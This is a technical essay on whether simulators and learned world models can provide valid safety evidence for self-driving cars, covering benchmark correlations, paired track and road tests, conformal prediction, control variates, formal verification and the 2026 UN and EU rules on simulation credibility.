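Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared two public benchmarks that differ much more. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan based on real sensor data, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the hand-built simulator CARLA, with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts. Wang and colleagues, who work at Bosch, collected published results for 15 planners and found complete pairs of scores for eight:

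| Planner | NAVSIM: avoiding collisions | NAVSIM: overall | Bench2Drive: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

They measured how well the rankings agree with Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between planner $i$'s ranks on the two benchmarks, and $n$ is the number of planners, it is

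$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the overall scores, SafeDrive's rank differs by two places and four other planners' ranks differ by one. The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho$ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. With only eight planners, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Bench2Drive scores also vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, which is more than some of the gaps in the table.

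For safety constraints, the separate scores matter more than the overall one. NAVSIM's score for progress along the route correlated at 0.83 with the Bench2Drive driving score, but its score for avoiding collisions correlated at only 0.45. Multiplying NAVSIM's progress score by its score for staying on the road gives a correlation of 0.90, the same as the full formula, even though this product leaves out collisions. One reason is that all eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, so that score barely distinguishes them. The 0.45 correlation is also very imprecise, with an interval from about −0.4 to 0.9.

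Another reason is that the Bench2Drive driving score measures progress as well as safety. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route scores 60, while one that stops safely halfway and never moves again scores 50. SafeDrive has the best collision score in NAVSIM but comes fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. I doubt this, because they say the scores they used come from a version of Bench2Drive that counts slow driving separately.

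Improving a planner's open-loop score can make it drive worse in closed loop. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) at Toyota and the University of North Texas adapted a published planner to a new vehicle in a new city. They trained it first on recorded human driving there and then to maximise its open-loop score. This raised the score from 0.698 to 0.809. But in 90 four-second closed-loop tests in NVIDIA's world model OmniDreams, the success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%. That drop is only about four tests, but the number of tests with a collision rose from four to about eleven.

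Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of each plan, where the planned speed was on average 0.70 m/s higher than the car's actual speed. The car drives only the first half-second of a plan before it makes a new one, so it keeps speeding up. This error barely affects the open-loop score, which changed by less than 0.001 when they made the start of the human driver's own path 1 m/s faster. They then trained the planner on recorded images while letting the car's speed and position follow from its own plans, and the closed-loop success rate rose to 95.2%.

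### Simulator against test track

Track tests use a real car, including its sensors and brakes, with a dummy in place of a person. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests on a track and in a simulator. Their method would also work for learned world models, but their results don't carry over directly because the simulator, LGSVL, was hand-built.

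Fremont and colleagues tested a Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, at the GoMentum test site in California. They built a virtual copy of the site from lidar scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The constraint required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

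Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke the constraint. Fremont and colleagues picked two failures and five passes and repeated them on the track, for 23 runs in total:

| | Track: constraint held | Track: constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator: pass** | 14 | 1 |
| **Simulator: fail** | 3 | 5 |

The track therefore confirmed 93.3% of the passes and 62.5% of the failures. One of the confirmed failures was a collision with the dummy.

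The table gives two false-pass rates. Of the 15 track runs that the simulator passed as safe, one was unsafe (6.7%, 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 32%). This rate helps in deciding whether to trust a pass. Of the six unsafe track runs, the simulator had wrongly passed one (17%, 95% confidence interval 0.4% to 64%), which estimates the share of dangers it misses. Both intervals are wide, and they may still be too narrow because they treat repeated runs of the same test as independent.

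The rates also depend on which tests Fremont and colleagues chose. They picked three of the five passes because similar tests had failed, and the false pass was one of these three. A random sample of simulated passes might have contained fewer false passes.

In the false pass, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator. The simulated margin was +3.35 metres and the real one was −0.56 metres, an error of 3.91 metres. A wide margin in the simulator therefore did not guarantee a safe result on the track. One test that Fremont and colleagues had classed as robustly safe had a smaller simulated margin of 2.95 metres, yet it passed all three of its track runs.

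Some of that error came from the track tests, because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied. In five track runs of another test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. To separate the two sources of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the largest deviation between two drives, counting one metre or one second as 1. It was between 5 and 11 when they compared the track with the simulator, and between 1 and 4 when they compared the simulations with each other. They concluded that the simulator was good at finding tests worth running on the track, but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

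Track tests are also slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half a day to complete around 25 runs. And the track can't show how real drivers and pedestrians respond to the car.

### Simulator against public road

Testers cannot repeat the same traffic on a public road, but they can record an event there and start a simulation from the same situation with the same software. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes such a comparison for a policy that controlled a real car, using junctions, bends and stops. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the policy drive for eight seconds.

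The paper reports a high correlation between real and simulated measurements, including how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and its distance from the nearest road user after ten seconds. A developer needs pairs like these to correct a simulator's estimates statistically. But the distance after ten seconds can be much larger than the smallest distance during the drive. A car that almost hits a cyclist in the fifth second may be well clear of everybody by the tenth. We also can't tell from a high correlation in ordinary driving how many violations the simulator misses.

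Zhu and colleagues' paper has "real vehicles" in its title, but the planner's closed-loop results, including the 95.2%, all come from simulation. The paper does use 13.2 kilometres of real driving, recorded downtown with a person at the wheel, and part of the perception software also runs on their test vehicle. The 95.2% isn't an estimate of success on the road, also because they chose half of the 90 tests where the original planner had failed in open loop.

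In the first of two checks on the world model, the simulated car followed the human driver's recorded path and completed all 90 tests. The second check compared the planner's responses to real images with its responses to the simulator's versions of the same images. The endpoints of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of images.

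Zhu and colleagues conclude that the simulation itself doesn't cause failures. The checks support this for driving close to the recorded path, but 99.0% agreement doesn't rule out that the simulation caused some failures. The planner makes seven or eight plans per test, so if disagreements were independent, about 7% of tests would contain at least one, which is more than the 4.8% of tests that the best planner failed.

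Neither check can detect a false pass. The human drive contained no incidents, so there was no real violation for the simulator to miss. The simulations also have the limits of log replay, because other road users follow their recorded paths.

comma.ai's road results show how much drivers used its policies, not whether a simulated test had predicted their mistakes, and Wayve's L4 claim about GAIA-3 still lacks published figures.

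Lambertenghi and colleagues' review suggests that good evidence is rare. Of its 235 studies, 103 propose a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality without setting out to measure it. Only 28 examine whether the driving software behaves realistically in simulation, and nine examine whether a driving policy transfers. Almost all the studies (94%) report some measurement or validation, but only 61 report more than one of four kinds of result: sensor data, the software's behaviour, the car's physical motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only one kind can't show, for example, that an error in the simulated lidar led to a missed collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that measuring several kinds doesn't establish such a link by itself.

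In 28 of the studies, a real car drives while some or all of its surroundings are virtual, so these are not road tests. Using a real car avoids errors from simulating the brakes and steering, but the simulated traffic can still be wrong. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it may miss paired tests that companies have run but not published.

A fleet operator is in the best position to pair real drives with simulations, but violations are rare even for a large fleet. If a policy breaks a constraint once in 10,000 drives, the operator has to pair about 100,000 drives with simulations to check the simulator against ten real violations.

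### Why a correct ranking doesn't give a correct rate

Even a perfect correlation with the road wouldn't make a simulator's failure rates correct. Suppose a developer tests three policies and later learns how often each breaks a constraint on the road:

| Policy | Violations per 10,000 simulated drives | Violations per 10,000 road drives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 40 |

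The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are exactly 1. But if the safety limit is five violations per 10,000 drives, all three policies pass in simulation but exceed the limit on the road. Multiplying all the simulated rates by the same positive number changes neither correlation, so neither can show that the rates are ten times too low.

Pseudo-simulation scores have a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, but they are usually lower. The gap between UniAD and SparseDriveV2 looks small on NAVSIM (83.4 and 92.0), but on Bench2Drive SparseDriveV2 scores almost twice as high as UniAD.

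A ranking is enough for a developer who only has to choose the safer of policies A and B. If one of them has a long record on the road, the ranking can also limit the other's possible failure rate. For example, if B is known to break the constraint 20 times in 10,000 drives and the simulator correctly ranks A as safer, A's rate must be below 20 in 10,000, but it could be 19 or 1.

This argument holds only if the simulator is right about A and B in particular, and a high correlation across many other policies is only indirect evidence that it is. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures well among models of the same design, but not across different designs. If A was also trained in the simulator used to rank it, model exploitation could explain its better score.

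### Waymo's recalls

Some failures become known only after a company releases its software. In 2026, Waymo issued recalls over how its cars handled flooded roads and closed construction zones. Its simulated and real-world testing together had not kept these problems out of the released software.

We can't tell from the recalls how good Waymo's simulator is. The software may have passed simulated tests that it should have failed, which would be a false pass. But it's also possible that Waymo didn't simulate the situations in question, or that engineers saw the failures and underestimated how often they would happen. There is no known evidence that the Waymo World Model was at fault in either recall.

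The flooded cul-de-sac in Waymo's demonstration of that model is weak evidence about the recalls. It shows that Waymo can generate a flooded street, but not that Waymo tested its released software on one, or that the simulated water produced the sensor readings that real water would. Waymo could check for a false pass by simulating the recorded road events with the software version that was driving at the time.

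## Can simulator error be bounded well enough to support a safety claim?

Paired tests measure a simulator's error in situations that somebody has already driven. A safety claim also covers new situations, so the developer needs to bound the simulator's error in those or correct for it.

### A limit from 99 paired tests

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose a developer picks 99 scenarios at random from a large set and runs the same policy through each of them, once in the simulator and once on a test track. The developer then does the following:

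1. For each scenario, subtract the real minimum distance to other road users from the simulated one. A positive result means that the simulator showed more room than there was.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 95th. Say it is 1.4 metres.
3. Run a new scenario from the same set in the simulator only, and pass it if the simulated distance exceeds 1.4 metres.

With $k$ pairs and an accepted error probability of $\alpha$, the limit is the result with rank

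$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

which is 100 × 0.95 = 95 here. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. It can exceed the 95th smallest of the others only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of at most 5%. If the simulated distance is above 1.4 metres but the real car hits something, the error must be above 1.4 metres, so

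$$P(D_{\text{sim}} > 1.4 \text{ and } D_{\text{road}} \le 0) \;\le\; P(D_{\text{sim}} - D_{\text{road}} > 1.4) \;\le\; 0.05$$

The argument requires no assumptions about how the simulator works or how its errors are distributed, so it suits learned world models, which engineers can't check part by part.

A stricter guarantee requires more pairs. With 99 pairs, the developer can get the probability that a new error exceeds the limit down to 1% at best, by using the largest error as the limit. A probability of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 pairs. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of pairs, so there is no finite limit.

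### What the 5% covers

The 5% is an average over all scenarios, including those that fail in the simulator. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 new scenarios and only 100 pass. About 50 of the 1,000 may have errors above 1.4 metres. All 50 could be among the passes without violating the guarantee, so up to half of the passes may be false. If 800 pass, up to 6.25% may be false. Large errors are likely to be over-represented among the passes, because overestimating the distance helps a scenario to pass.

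The developer can get a guarantee for passes by fixing the pass mark in advance, say at 2 metres, and measuring the simulator's error only on paired scenarios that pass in the simulator. If the 95th smallest of 99 such errors is below 2 metres, a new pass has at most a 5% chance of being false. This takes more track time because the developer has to find 99 scenarios that pass.

The guarantee also averages over conditions. If 4% of the scenarios involve ice, the simulator could be badly wrong about all of them and the guarantee would still hold. A separate guarantee for ice needs 99 pairs from icy scenarios.

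The true probability of exceeding the limit also depends on which 99 pairs the developer happens to draw, and 5% is its average over all possible draws. For 95% of draws, the probability is between about 1.7% and 10%, but the developer can't tell from the 99 pairs where in that range it is.

Changing the policy invalidates the guarantee, because the simulator may have larger errors for the new policy's actions. Changing the mix of scenarios has the same effect, for example when the company expands to a city with more roadworks. A search for failures changes the mix too, because it selects scenarios in which the simulator's errors are unusual.

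Collecting the pairs also takes a lot of work. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, about eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario. At that rate, setting up 99 different scenarios would take about ten working weeks.

### Correcting many simulated drives with a few real ones

Conformal prediction limits the error in a single test. When developers want an average over many drives, they can combine a few paired drives with many simulated ones, using a statistical method called control variates. *Sim2Val* applies it to driving with the estimator

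$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \;-\; \beta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j\right)$$

where

- $F_i$ is the measurement on the road in the $i$-th of $n$ paired drives;
- $G_i$ is the simulator's measurement for the same drive;
- $G'_j$ is its measurement in the $j$-th of $k$ further simulations;
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the closest distance averages 10.0 metres over 100 road drives and 11.0 metres in simulations of the same drives. In 10,000 further simulations it averages 10.4 metres. In simulation, then, the 100 paired drives happened to have 0.6 metres more room than usual. With $\beta = 0.8$, the developer subtracts 0.48 metres from the road average and gets 9.52 metres. If the simulator adds the same amount to every distance, the estimate doesn't change, because the correction depends only on the difference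 between the two simulated averages.

With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the road and simulated measurements. If simulated drives are plentiful, $k/(k+n)$ is close to 1, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to 1 − 0.81, or 19% of what it would be without the simulator. The 100 paired drives are then as informative as about 526 road drives alone. A correlation of 0.5 only cuts the variance to 75%.

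*Sim2Val* tested this at NVIDIA with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For junctions, it combined 138 road drives, each paired with a simulation, with 781 further simulations. Adding the further simulations changed the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle from 10.6 to 9.6 metres and reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 road drives. The correlation between paired road and simulated results was 0.995, so most of the remaining variance came from the limited number of simulations. For bends, 75 pairs and 423 further simulations reduced the variance by 69.5%.

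These simulations copied real scenes, which is easier than inventing new ones, and average distance is a poor guide to collisions. The method reduced variance less when *Sim2Val* used open-loop tests, which need less compute, to estimate closed-loop results on nuPlan. Open-loop and closed-loop results had a correlation of only about 0.43 for how often time to collision fell below one second at junctions, so even unlimited open-loop tests would remove only 18% of the variance. Training a small network to predict the closed-loop result from all the open-loop measurements and scene features raised the largest reduction in variance across two measurements from 22% to 35%.

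The method did little to help in an experiment with a four-legged robot. The correlation between the robot's simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Using 50 of the 200 paired tests to train a prediction network raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was only about 6% lower than with real tests alone.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to test robots that handle objects. In its basic form, this method starts with the simulated average and adds the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the paired trials:

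$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - G_i)$$

This is the control-variate estimator with $\beta = 1$ and $N$ further simulations. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 can increase the variance when simulated results correlate weakly with real ones. If the two have equal variance and simulations are plentiful, the estimator's variance is $2(1-\rho)$ times that from real trials alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. That is 20% at a correlation of 0.9 but 140% at 0.3, where the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. Estimating the best $\beta$ from the data largely avoids this problem.

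### When no violation turns up in the pairs

For a violation rate, $F$ is 1 if the road drive violated the constraint and 0 otherwise. If none of the paired road drives contains a violation, every $F_i$ is zero, so the estimated covariance between road and simulator is zero, and so is the estimated $\beta$. The method then returns a violation rate of zero with no apparent uncertainty, regardless of the simulation results. If $\beta$ is instead fixed at 1 and the paired simulations also contain no violations, the method returns the simulator's own rate without correction.

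*Sim2Val* acknowledges that its method estimates averages rather than rare, extreme outcomes, and that it treats drives as random samples even though developers often collect interesting ones on purpose.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) makes the correction separately for each candidate scenario. It estimates how badly the real target system would do by combining a model learned from the few tests of that system with many runs of a cheaper substitute on similar scenarios. The tester can then run the next test of the target where a failure looks likely. This helps find failures, but the results don't give a failure rate, because the tester no longer chooses scenarios at random.

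### Proving safety inside a learned model

Any finite number of simulated drives can miss a failure. Formal verification instead calculates what can happen from a range of starting states at once. The reachable set at a given moment contains every state the system could be in at that moment. If none of those states is unsafe, no starting state in the range can lead to an unsafe state at that moment.

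Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, applied this to controllers that work from camera images. Their world model is far simpler than a driving simulator. It replaces only the camera, turning the system's physical state into one greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels, while known equations describe the motion. It is deterministic, so the same state always gives the same image. They trained it to match real images and also to make the controller respond as it would to the real image. Verification then takes these steps:

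1. Divide the possible starting states into thousands of small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate a set that contains every image the model can generate from it.
3. Calculate a set that contains every action the controller can take in response to those images.
4. Use the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat for 20 steps.
5. Enlarge the final set to allow for the world model's error, and certify the cell if the enlarged set lies inside the goal.

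They represent each set as a star set, which is a centre plus combinations of a few direction vectors:

$$S = \{\,c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\}$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, $\alpha$ is how far to go along each, and $C$ and $d$ set the limits on $\alpha$. Linear layers of a network turn one star set exactly into another. For the other layers, the program calculates a slightly larger set that is sure to contain the true one. The program can therefore fail to certify a safe cell, but it can't certify one that is unsafe in the model.

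The allowance for model error comes from conformal prediction. Geng and colleagues ran the controller from the same random starting states with the real camera and with the world model. For each pair of runs, they recorded the largest difference at any step,

$$\delta = \max_{t}\,\lVert s_t - \hat s_t \rVert_1$$

where $s_t$ is the state with the real camera and $\hat s_t$ the state with the model, and the double bars add up the differences in position, speed and so on. The 95% limit on $\delta$ is the amount by which they enlarge the final set.

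The method was tested on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. Running 100 starting states from each cell with the real camera checked which cells really succeed.

| | 95% limit on model error | Successful cells certified without the allowance | Successful cells certified with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
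| Car on a hill | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The method certified no cell in which a test run failed. But for the pole, allowing for model error removed most of the certificates. The pole has to end within 12 degrees of upright, and the allowance for model error takes up 5.3 degrees (0.093 radians), so the calculated set has to fit within the remaining 6.7 degrees. Small errors also grow quickly in an unstable system such as a balanced pole.

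A toy program draws the "real camera" images in these experiments, so the results don't show how large the error would be for a camera on a road. Geng and colleagues also enlarge only the final set, which is enough to check that a goal is reached at the end. To check a safety constraint, which has to hold throughout, they would have to enlarge the set at every step. The 95% is again an average over starting states, so if the pairs come from the whole range, the model could be wrong in most runs from one certified cell.

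In a later version of the work, Geng and colleagues added a braking system and sped up the calculations, but dropped the allowance for model error. They say the certificates hold only for the system with the world model in it, and leave transfer to the real system for future work. Even without the allowance, their best method left 55.6% of the braking system's starting states undecided after 800 seconds.

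A deterministic model also generates only one image per state, but a stationary car 30 metres ahead looks different in fog and in sunshine. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. Its verifier covers every combination of conditions within those ranges, including cases where the conditions change from one image to the next.

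Akinwande and colleagues tested the program on a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel colour images from the simulator CARLA. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In 550 hours on a graphics processor, the program proved 4,677 cells safe and found a failure in 3,498. It left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because it hadn't analysed them yet. They estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 hours.

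Better driving software is harder to verify. The network that estimated the distance to the obstacle in this test was off by 0.38 metres on average. A larger network of a more modern design was off by 0.17 metres, but the program proved only 10 cells safe with it in about ten hours of computing, compared with 120 for the smaller network. The test scene also contains just one obstacle, which never moves, and the world model for the colour images has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 15 billion for Wayve's GAIA-3. Verifying a driving policy in a model like GAIA-3 is far beyond these methods.

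The value of a proof also depends on how accurate the model is. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their generated images match held-out ones, but the held-out images also came from the CARLA simulator, and they acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that the model matches a real camera.

### Refusing to give a verdict

All of these guarantees depend on new tests resembling the old ones. A simulator could therefore detect when a test falls outside its declared envelope and return no verdict. Oefinger and colleagues require this from level L2 upwards, and suggest conformal prediction and disagreement within an ensemble of models as ways to detect such tests.

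To combine the two, a developer could run each test in five versions of the world model and measure how much their predicted margins differ. The developer would first do this for 99 familiar tests and set the threshold at the 95th smallest disagreement. The simulator would then reject any new test with a higher disagreement.

This procedure guarantees that the simulator will refuse at most 5% of familiar tests, again on average, but the simulator might not refuse unfamiliar ones, because models trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction.

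A detector that looks only at the generated images can also miss a departure when the world model ignores an unusual command and shows an ordinary road, because nothing in the images looks wrong. In the ReSim experiments, for example, Vista didn't follow a command to steer off the road. The detector therefore needs to take the policy's actions into account as well as the images.

How often the detector checks also matters. If it rejects 1% of familiar steps, independently of one another, it will reject about 63% of familiar 100-step rollouts. Using one score for the whole rollout, such as the largest disagreement at any step, avoids this.

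A stricter threshold rejects more unfamiliar tests, but it also rejects more dangerous scenarios, because crashes and near-crashes are rare in the training data. A simulator that accepts only ordinary driving could be very accurate on the tests it accepts and still be of little use for safety testing.

Oefinger and colleagues see no reliable general-purpose detector yet and call for researchers to develop some and compare them on common tests. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 1% of unfamiliar inputs, it would have to catch all of 299 inputs known to be unfamiliar. The result would apply only to the kinds of unfamiliarity in those examples, which can't be collected for situations no one has thought of.

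Refusals also change which tests remain, so a developer who uses conformal prediction afterwards has to apply the same refusal rule to the paired tests. Otherwise, the 5% no longer applies to the tests that the simulator accepts.

### How this compares with the rarity of crashes

A 5% chance of a hidden collision per scenario is very high by road safety standards. If we count each scenario as a mile of driving, conformal prediction would need about 1.3 million paired tests to reach the human injury rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures, and about 92 million to reach the death rate.

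Control variates need fewer drives than counting alone, but still a great many. For an event with probability $\theta$ per run, *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), which is about power grids, calculates that plain sampling takes about $400/\theta$ runs to estimate the probability to within 10% at 95% confidence. A correlation of 0.9 with plentiful simulations cuts this to about $76/\theta$. Applied to miles of driving, the requirements are as follows:

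| | Miles needed by counting alone | Paired miles needed at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 520 million | 99 million |
| Deaths | 37 billion | 7 billion |

Waymo has driven 170.7 million driverless miles, so the largest fleets can reach the figure for injuries. But those miles covered many versions of the software, and every mile would need a matching simulation. A correlation of 0.9 is also very hard to achieve for such rare events. If crashes are equally common on the road and in the simulator, nine out of ten road crashes must also occur in the matching simulation. If only half do, the correlation is about 0.5, and the figure for injuries rises to about 390 million miles.

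Developers can reply that simulation only has to support part of a safety argument. *Sim2Val* describes its method as one element of validation, alongside work on rare outcomes and known types of failure. For example, developers can estimate how often a hazard occurs from real driving, and use simulation to estimate how likely the policy is to handle it badly.

Suppose a fleet meets a sharp cut-in once every 1,000 miles, and the company wants cut-ins to cause at most one collision per 10 million miles. The policy may then fail in at most one in 10,000 cut-ins. Conformal prediction could support that limit with 9,999 paired cut-ins. A fleet would need about 10 million miles to meet that many, but pairing only the cut-ins is far easier than pairing all the driving. A 5% failure limit from 99 track tests would allow one collision per 20,000 miles, which is 500 times the target rate. This approach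 also covers only hazards that someone has already identified.

Because crashes are rare, another approach is to count milder events. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator appears to underestimate the near-miss rate by about a third, although a difference of this size could be due to chance. The paper's check gives a confidence of about 0.83 in the simulator, below the required 0.95.

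The paper proposes that if a simulator passes a check of this kind, its results can be combined with road data through "no worse than" reasoning. This reasoning uses strong evidence that the road rate is no higher than the simulated rate to support a claim based on both simulation and road data. Near-misses are common enough to make such a check practical. Extending the claim to serious crashes requires also assuming that a simulator that reproduces near-misses accurately will accurately reproduce how often they turn into collisions.

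## What do regulators and standards require of a learned simulator?

A manufacturer that wants to use simulated tests as legal evidence must convince a regulator that its simulator is accurate enough. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes technical rules for vehicles, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The rules require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The procedure for showing this, called a credibility assessment, documents why a simulation is accurate enough for a stated use.

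### Two sets of rules with different dates

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and relies on type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. It serves as a template for national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country in the agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of the template, and should notify the UN forum in writing if it can't.

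Votes under the 1998 agreement require consensus, while a qualified majority is enough under the 1958 agreement, according to the Council of the EU. The session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including the EU, China and the United States, voted for the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June and three abstained. The regulation entered the UN's Global Registry that day.

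No. 185 takes longer to enter into force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It would then enter into force immediately, around 30 January 2027, not within about a month, as some reports said after the June vote. The Global Technical Regulation binds manufacturers only where a country has written it into its own law.

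### What the UN rules ask for

In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted both sets of rules explained that they rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on three duties of the manufacturer. It must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must monitor its cars in service and report on them. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for its intended use. The evidence must come from virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary of the Global Technical Regulation in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). A pass in simulation therefore has no fixed legal value and counts for as much as the safety case can justify.

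According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, the manufacturer must show that its simulation toolchain (the simulator with its models, data and supporting programs) is credible and well understood. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The assessor also runs confirmatory tests, which check claims in the safety case. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal to explain this part of the draft, allows the assessor to run these tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This saves time, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the results will contain the same errors as the manufacturer's, and only a track or road test could reveal a false pass.

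Assessors still have little guidance on applying No. 185. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment rule, and assessment rules that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents. The May draft of a guidance document meant to help assessors explained the rules with examples and covered "simulation credibility frameworks", but the document creates no new obligations, according to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The drafters worked through nearly 60 requests for changes over the summer. In September, the UN working party on automated vehicles sent the revised text to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global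 Technical Regulation* (2026). No. 185 may therefore enter into force about two months before its guidance is final.

A separate UN group on artificial intelligence in vehicles is compiling definitions, a list of uses and a reference document, which it plans to submit in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to this group that manufacturers also run an "AI management system", with procedures for training data, validation and changes to models. The proposal would regulate how a company works with AI instead of prescribing tests for each product.

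### A credibility assessment step by step

The EU has had such a procedure since 2022. The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles includes criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains, and sets them out in an annex. The United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems has a similar annex, and the JRC, the Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on the EU version. The EU procedure works roughly as follows:

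1. **Intended use.** The manufacturer describes what the simulator is for, which conditions it covers, and its assumptions and known limits.
2. **Criticality.** The manufacturer considers how much the simulated results influence decisions about the car, and how badly people could be hurt if the results are wrong. A more critical tool needs a fuller assessment.
3. **Management.** The manufacturer keeps every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for approval, and makes each result traceable to its version. It also documents the team's expertise, the origin and quality of the data, and how it fitted the models to the data.
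4. **Verification.** Engineers check that the software computes what they intended, that numerical errors are small, and which inputs affect the results most.
5. **Validation.** The manufacturer compares simulated results with physical tests, using measures and accuracy thresholds suited to the intended use.
6. **Uncertainty.** The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models, works out its effect on the results, and adds a safety margin to allow for it.
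7. **Independent check.** The assessor audits the documents and may test the toolchain. If simulated and physical results don't match well enough, the assessor may ask for more tests.

Suppose a manufacturer uses a hand-built simulator to test emergency braking from 20 m/s, and accepts an error of up to 5% in stopping distance. The simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in 33.3 metres. On the track, the real car takes 34.5 metres, so the error is 3.5% and the simulator passes validation. If worn tyres reduce the real car's deceleration by 5%, it stops in 36.3 metres. To allow for both differences, the manufacturer should count a simulated test as a pass only if the car has at least three metres to spare.

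The manufacturer chose the 5% threshold in this example. The EU procedure requires thresholds but doesn't specify their values, because parking and motorway tests need different ones.

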